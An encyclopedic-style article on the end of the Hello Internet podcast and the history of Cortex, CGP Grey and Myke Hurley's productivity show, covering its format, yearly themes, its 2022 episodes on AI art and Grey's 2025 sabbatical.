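The last episode, "Dog Bingo", appeared on 28 February 2020. It is number 136, but there are only 133 numbered episodes, because the hosts skipped 76, 116 and 133 around the Christmas specials, though they skipped no number for the 2017 special. There are also 18 unnumbered specials, which bring the total to 151. These are a bonus episode about the flag shortlist, three on *Star Wars* films, twelve short ones for Christmas 2018, and the vinyl and wax-cylinder recordings.

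On 18 May 2020, Haran replied to a Reddit thread that asked fans to stop hounding him and Grey for new episodes. He said the show had never had a schedule but was now on a "HI-atus". No episode has followed, and accounts of the show's status still rely on that message. Haran has continued with other podcasts, including one for Numberphile, and Grey went on making Cortex.

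## Cortex, the podcast with Myke Hurley

Cortex began on 3 June 2015, while Grey was still making Hello Internet with Haran. His co-host, Myke Hurley, is a British podcaster who had started podcasting in 2010 and had recently become self-employed. In August 2014, Hurley and the American podcaster Stephen Hackett had founded Relay, a podcast network then called Relay FM. Advertising and paid memberships fund the network. Every September its hosts raise money for St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, and they had raised more than $4 million by 2025.

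According to Amazon Music, Hurley proposed the show after learning that Grey put sleep on his calendar. In the tenth-anniversary episode of Cortex, Hurley explained more generally that he and Grey were already good friends who often met for lunch in London and liked talking about work. Hurley was originally meant to question Grey about how he worked, but over time Hurley's own work took up more of the conversation.

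### The ten-episode trial

Grey committed to ten episodes, the same limit he had set for Hello Internet. He was again afraid of running out of things to say, since one man's working habits seemed like a subject they might soon exhaust. He also didn't know whether anyone would listen. He agreed to a weekly schedule only because it would answer both questions sooner, but it turned out to be unsustainable.

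Listeners often ask whether Grey secretly expected to go on, and he says he didn't. The limit set a point at which the hosts had to decide whether to continue. If they had stopped there, they would still have had a complete short series that earned some advertising money. They probably recorded at least two episodes before releasing the first, so they began without knowing how people would react. By the fifth or sixth they knew they would continue, and after the tenth they slowed to one every two weeks.

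Hurley had always been confident they would get past ten. He had even found sponsors for the first episode, which he doubts he could do for a new show today.

In 2025 a listener asked Grey what odds he would have given in 2015 of Cortex lasting ten years, and he answered zero. He has since adopted a rule of never treating anything in ordinary life as less than 5 per cent likely. That is the chance of rolling a given number on a twenty-sided die and, he thinks, the smallest percentage people can grasp. The rule doesn't work for estimating probabilities, because thirty unlikely futures, only one of which can happen, would add up to at least 150 per cent. But it would have reminded him in 2015 to allow for the chance that Cortex would last.

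### What a podcast eats

Hurley opens his other shows by naming the network and the programme. Grey refused to do this on Cortex, where episodes start in the middle of a conversation and end abruptly. By 2025 Grey had forgotten the argument, but when Hurley described it, he was delighted to find that he still agreed with his earlier position.

They also disagreed about how much to edit. Hurley thought Grey wanted a crazy amount of editing, and Grey kept asking for more. Grey now considers Hurley the better editor of the two. They have since hired an editor, but both still go through each episode themselves. Hurley found that cutting out his own verbal habits gradually taught him to avoid them when speaking.

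Grey and Hurley prefer to record apart. Grey thinks people in the same room explain less to each other, which makes a show slightly worse for listeners. The first time they recorded on a trip together, for the episode "Dropping Acid", they sat in separate rooms of the same hotel and talked over Skype. They had been to Facebook to try an Oculus virtual-reality headset. Grey later gave in and recorded face to face, though both still find it odd and tiring. Hurley's main complaint about Grey is that he moves recording dates, sometimes twice, and then starts late because he has changed his equipment at the last minute.

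Grey says "a podcast has to eat something", and that it can feed on the news, guests or the lives of its hosts. News is the easiest because it never runs out and listeners want reactions to it. Grey thinks some of the best shows draw on their hosts' lives, and he wanted Cortex to be worth hearing years later, even when the devices it discussed were obsolete. He therefore tries to talk about how he and Hurley think about using a tool as well as about the tool itself. This approach requires the hosts to keep finding something to say, which Hurley calls the main production challenge of the show.

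The show went from weekly to fortnightly and then to roughly monthly, which reflects some of the strain. Play Podcasts lists 2016 as the busiest year, with 24 episodes, and gives a typical length of about an hour and a half. Hurley says Cortex has the largest audience of anything he makes. In 2022 he said about 15 per cent of the audience listened on Spotify, which surprised Grey, who would have guessed 3 per cent. Listeners can pay $7 a month or $70 a year for Moretex, a version with extra material and no advertisements.

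### Apps, themes and books

Hurley dealt with the shortage of subjects partly by scheduling an annual episode on each of three topics: the hosts' apps, their equipment and their yearly themes. These episodes had the most downloads, and listeners were the most likely to finish them. In Relay's 140-minute *State of the Apps 2025* (2024), Grey and Hurley discussed the software they worked with, what had changed since the year before and how they had arranged their phones' home screens.

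Grey and Hurley compared home screens in the first episode, and Grey described Hurley's as "clown vomit". Ten years later, Grey looked at both again and gave his own an A plus and Hurley a prize for most improved.

A yearly theme is a word or phrase that guides a year's decisions in place of fixed resolutions. Grey describes it as a prism through which to run each choice, and he especially recommends themes to do with intentionality. For example, someone who spends too many evenings scrolling through a phone might declare a year of intentionality. One bad week would break a resolution to scroll for no more than half an hour a day. With a theme, the person instead asks whether they meant to do something or drifted into it. They can ask the same question about a party invitation or an offer of extra work, which the half-hour limit would not cover. A theme is hard to fail, but for the same reason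 it may be hard to tell in December whether it made any difference.

Listeners most often ask whether all this organising takes more time than it saves. Hurley replies that trying new systems is a hobby, so even failed experiments are fun. Grey agrees that it's fun and adds that the time can't be wasted, because he and Hurley talk about it on the show. He says they would both do less of it without Cortex. He accepts that this doesn't apply to everyone. Most listeners have no podcast to fill, which is a good reason not to copy the hosts too closely, but Grey thinks they can use the hosts' reasoning.

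The hosts also have an occasional book club, mostly for business and self-help books. Grey's show notes for the anniversary link to episode 59, on *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*, and episode 165, on *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Grey likes the *7 Habits* episode best because the book has the most "madness" in it. Hurley's favourites are the two episodes on *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a book they both hated. They returned to it in episode 120 to discuss the replication crisis, the discovery that many published psychology findings do not hold up when other researchers repeat the experiments. In 2025 they dismissed the book as wrong and said that its author agreed, but Kahneman had admitted only to putting too much faith in small studies of priming, the subject of one chapter.

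Grey and Hurley sell products under the name Cortex Brand, including the Theme System Journal, a notebook for following a theme from day to day. Hurley had not expected to want another side project, but found he loved making physical things. Once a year, they also sell T-shirts and sweaters with the show's logo. In October 2022, they talked about artificial intelligence for so long that they went back and inserted an announcement of the sale, so that customers would not have to wait an hour and a half to hear about it.

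### The AI art episodes

That conversation was the second of two on AI art, and Grey later named both among his favourites. They came out in September and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released.

In *The Ethics of AI Art*, Grey showed Hurley pictures of Kermit the Frog in the styles of various films, including *Blade Runner 2049* and Hayao Miyazaki's *Spirited Away*. People had made them by typing a sentence into DALL-E, an image generator. Both hosts were impressed, and Hurley said he would have believed that someone had built a puppet or drawn the picture by hand. But he disliked the technology, first because he worried that nobody would be able to tell what was true once anyone could produce a convincing photograph in seconds. He also worried about illustrators' livelihoods, and he objected that the software could imitate Miyazaki only because its makers had fed it Miyazaki's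 work. He doubted that a computer could ever have a human's artistic vision, and he didn't see why anyone needed it to have one.

Grey shared most of these worries but not the doubt. He agreed that the programs were remixing existing work and thought they might keep doing so for a while, but he saw no reason they always would. Critics kept pointing to things the programs did badly, such as textures or lettering, and a few months later a new version did them better. He expected the objection "it can't be creative" to become outdated in the same way. He thought stock photography would be one of the first businesses to suffer.

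A research project called Textual Inversion disturbed Grey most. It taught a program to reproduce a style from a few examples. One set of examples came from an artist on the website DeviantArt. Grey followed the link and found that she had died of cancer. The page restricted the images to non-commercial use. He acknowledged there might be a reasonable explanation, but it felt to him like taking advantage of her.

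By the time of *AI Art Will Make Marionettes Of Us All Before It Destroys The World*, about five weeks later, people could run an image generator on a Mac, and Meta had shown a program that turned sentences into short videos. Grey thought that language models, which produce text, mattered more. He read out a puzzle in which a man sees the most famous painting in a French museum and remembers the name of a cartoon character. The puzzle asks which country gave us the thing that character usually holds. The model identified the painting as the *Mona Lisa* and the painter as Leonardo da Vinci, whom Hurley had forgotten. It then connected the name to the Ninja Turtle Leonardo, who carries a katana, and answered Japan.

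Grey was even more struck by an experiment in which someone described a network of places to GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, and asked for the shortest route from one to another. About half the time it found the best route or something close. Grey introduced this as the travelling salesman problem, but that is the much harder problem of finding the shortest tour of many cities. Ordinary software can find the shortest route between two places instantly. His main point still holds, because nobody had programmed GPT-3 to find routes, and it had picked up something about them from text.

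Hurley now said that he valued the process, including the years of practice and the people working together, and that he could think of nothing worse than a film made to order from a typed request. He admitted that he couldn't fully explain why. This position is stronger than his earlier one because better software wouldn't make it wrong. But people might not stop practising. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still spend years learning the game. Few chess players, however, have to compete with a computer for paid work, as illustrators do.

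Grey objected that the technology "makes a marionette" of anyone who has ever put work in public. He had seen a demonstration of a voice assistant that used a famous actress's voice, apparently without her knowledge. He accepted Disney's recreation of James Earl Jones's voice for Darth Vader because Jones had agreed to it, and he didn't mind new paintings in the style of Leonardo, who has been dead for five centuries. Neither host could say where to draw the line between the recently dead and the long dead.

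Grey thought something would be lost even where nobody is wronged, because artists are partly defined by what they refuse to do. He had just abandoned a fully storyboarded video of 20 or 30 minutes, partly because it broke private rules that no viewer would have noticed. His best example was J. R. R. Tolkien, who began a sequel to *The Lord of the Rings* and gave it up. Grey thought a machine that supplied the endless sequels fans asked for would ruin the work they loved.

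The two also listened to parts of a fake interview of Steve Jobs by the podcaster Joe Rogan. It made Hurley feel safer in his job, since he couldn't imagine who would want to hear opinions that Jobs never held. Grey took it as a proof of concept and expected such things to get better.

He ended with three phases of "doom". In the first, easily generated material floods public discussion, and the most convincing versions spread whether or not they are true. In the second, language models take over much office work and damage the economy. The third is human extinction. He explained the first in some detail. It requires only a large volume of material and a process that selects the most convincing, so it could happen even if no machine had intentions of its own. He barely argued for the third, although he had made a longer case on Hello Internet in 2015. He said he hoped progress would level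 off, but the leading researchers he had asked thought it had barely begun. Hurley told him, unhappily, that none of this sounded crazy.

In 2025 Hurley still disliked art made with AI but had become very interested in AI as an assistant. He said he had opposed AI more completely in 2022 because he only knew about image generators, and he didn't mind if some listeners called him a hypocrite. Grey admired him for changing his mind in public, which he thinks the internet punishes, and called himself the less interesting one, "the person with the static opinion". In November 2024, according to Relay, he explained on the show why Apple's automatically suggested replies to messages felt "anti-human".

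### A decade of focus

Grey did not want to make an anniversary episode because he thought such episodes get lost in small details, but Hurley insisted. Grey looked for turning points instead, and decided that the previous ten years had an unintended theme of "focus".

It included hiring an animator, taking trips away to write, and Project Cyclops, in which Grey cut down the media he consumed. He still asks himself what he is letting into his mind, and he thinks the project helped lead to the yearly themes.

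Grey also revealed that Project Golem was his abandoned attempt to write an iPhone app. Listeners knew the name, but even Hurley had never heard what it meant. Grey had taken programming courses for the project after deciding that it was now or never. By the time Hurley tried to write an app and failed, Grey had already been through the same thing, but he kept quiet. Grey could no longer remember what his app was supposed to do. Giving it up meant admitting that he would never do something he had always imagined doing one day, and that pretending otherwise was hurting his existing projects.

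Grey identified the theme, "focus", only afterwards, and it is broad enough to cover hiring someone, travelling, reading less and quitting. He added a second theme, creative weirdness, for the experiments that fitted "focus" less well. He said the result was a life both "much bigger and much smaller" than before.

### The sabbatical

The anniversary episode, released on 29 May 2025, was also Grey's last before a break. Hurley announced the break near the beginning because he expected to be emotional and wanted listeners to know why. Grey was taking a sabbatical "to focus on some stuff" and would return later, but neither of them gave a date. Cortex Brand would continue, and so would the show, because Hurley did not want it to stop.

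Hurley replaced their conversations with *State of the Workflow*, a series of interviews about the equipment and apps people use and how they work. He promised that some guests would use Android and Windows, which listeners had waited a decade to hear about. Relay lists the YouTuber Austin Evans as the first guest, on 24 June 2025. Later guests included the inventor Simone Giertz, the video maker Hank Green and John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball. By Grey's own classification, the podcast had gone from using its hosts' lives as material to using guests.

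In February 2026 the series name disappeared from the episode titles, but the interviews continued at about one a month. radio.at's *Cortex* page lists episode 185, an interview with Patrick McGee, who wrote *Apple in China*, on 16 November 2026. Hurley conducted that interview and the four before it, and there is no record that Grey had returned by then. The show's description still names both men as hosts.
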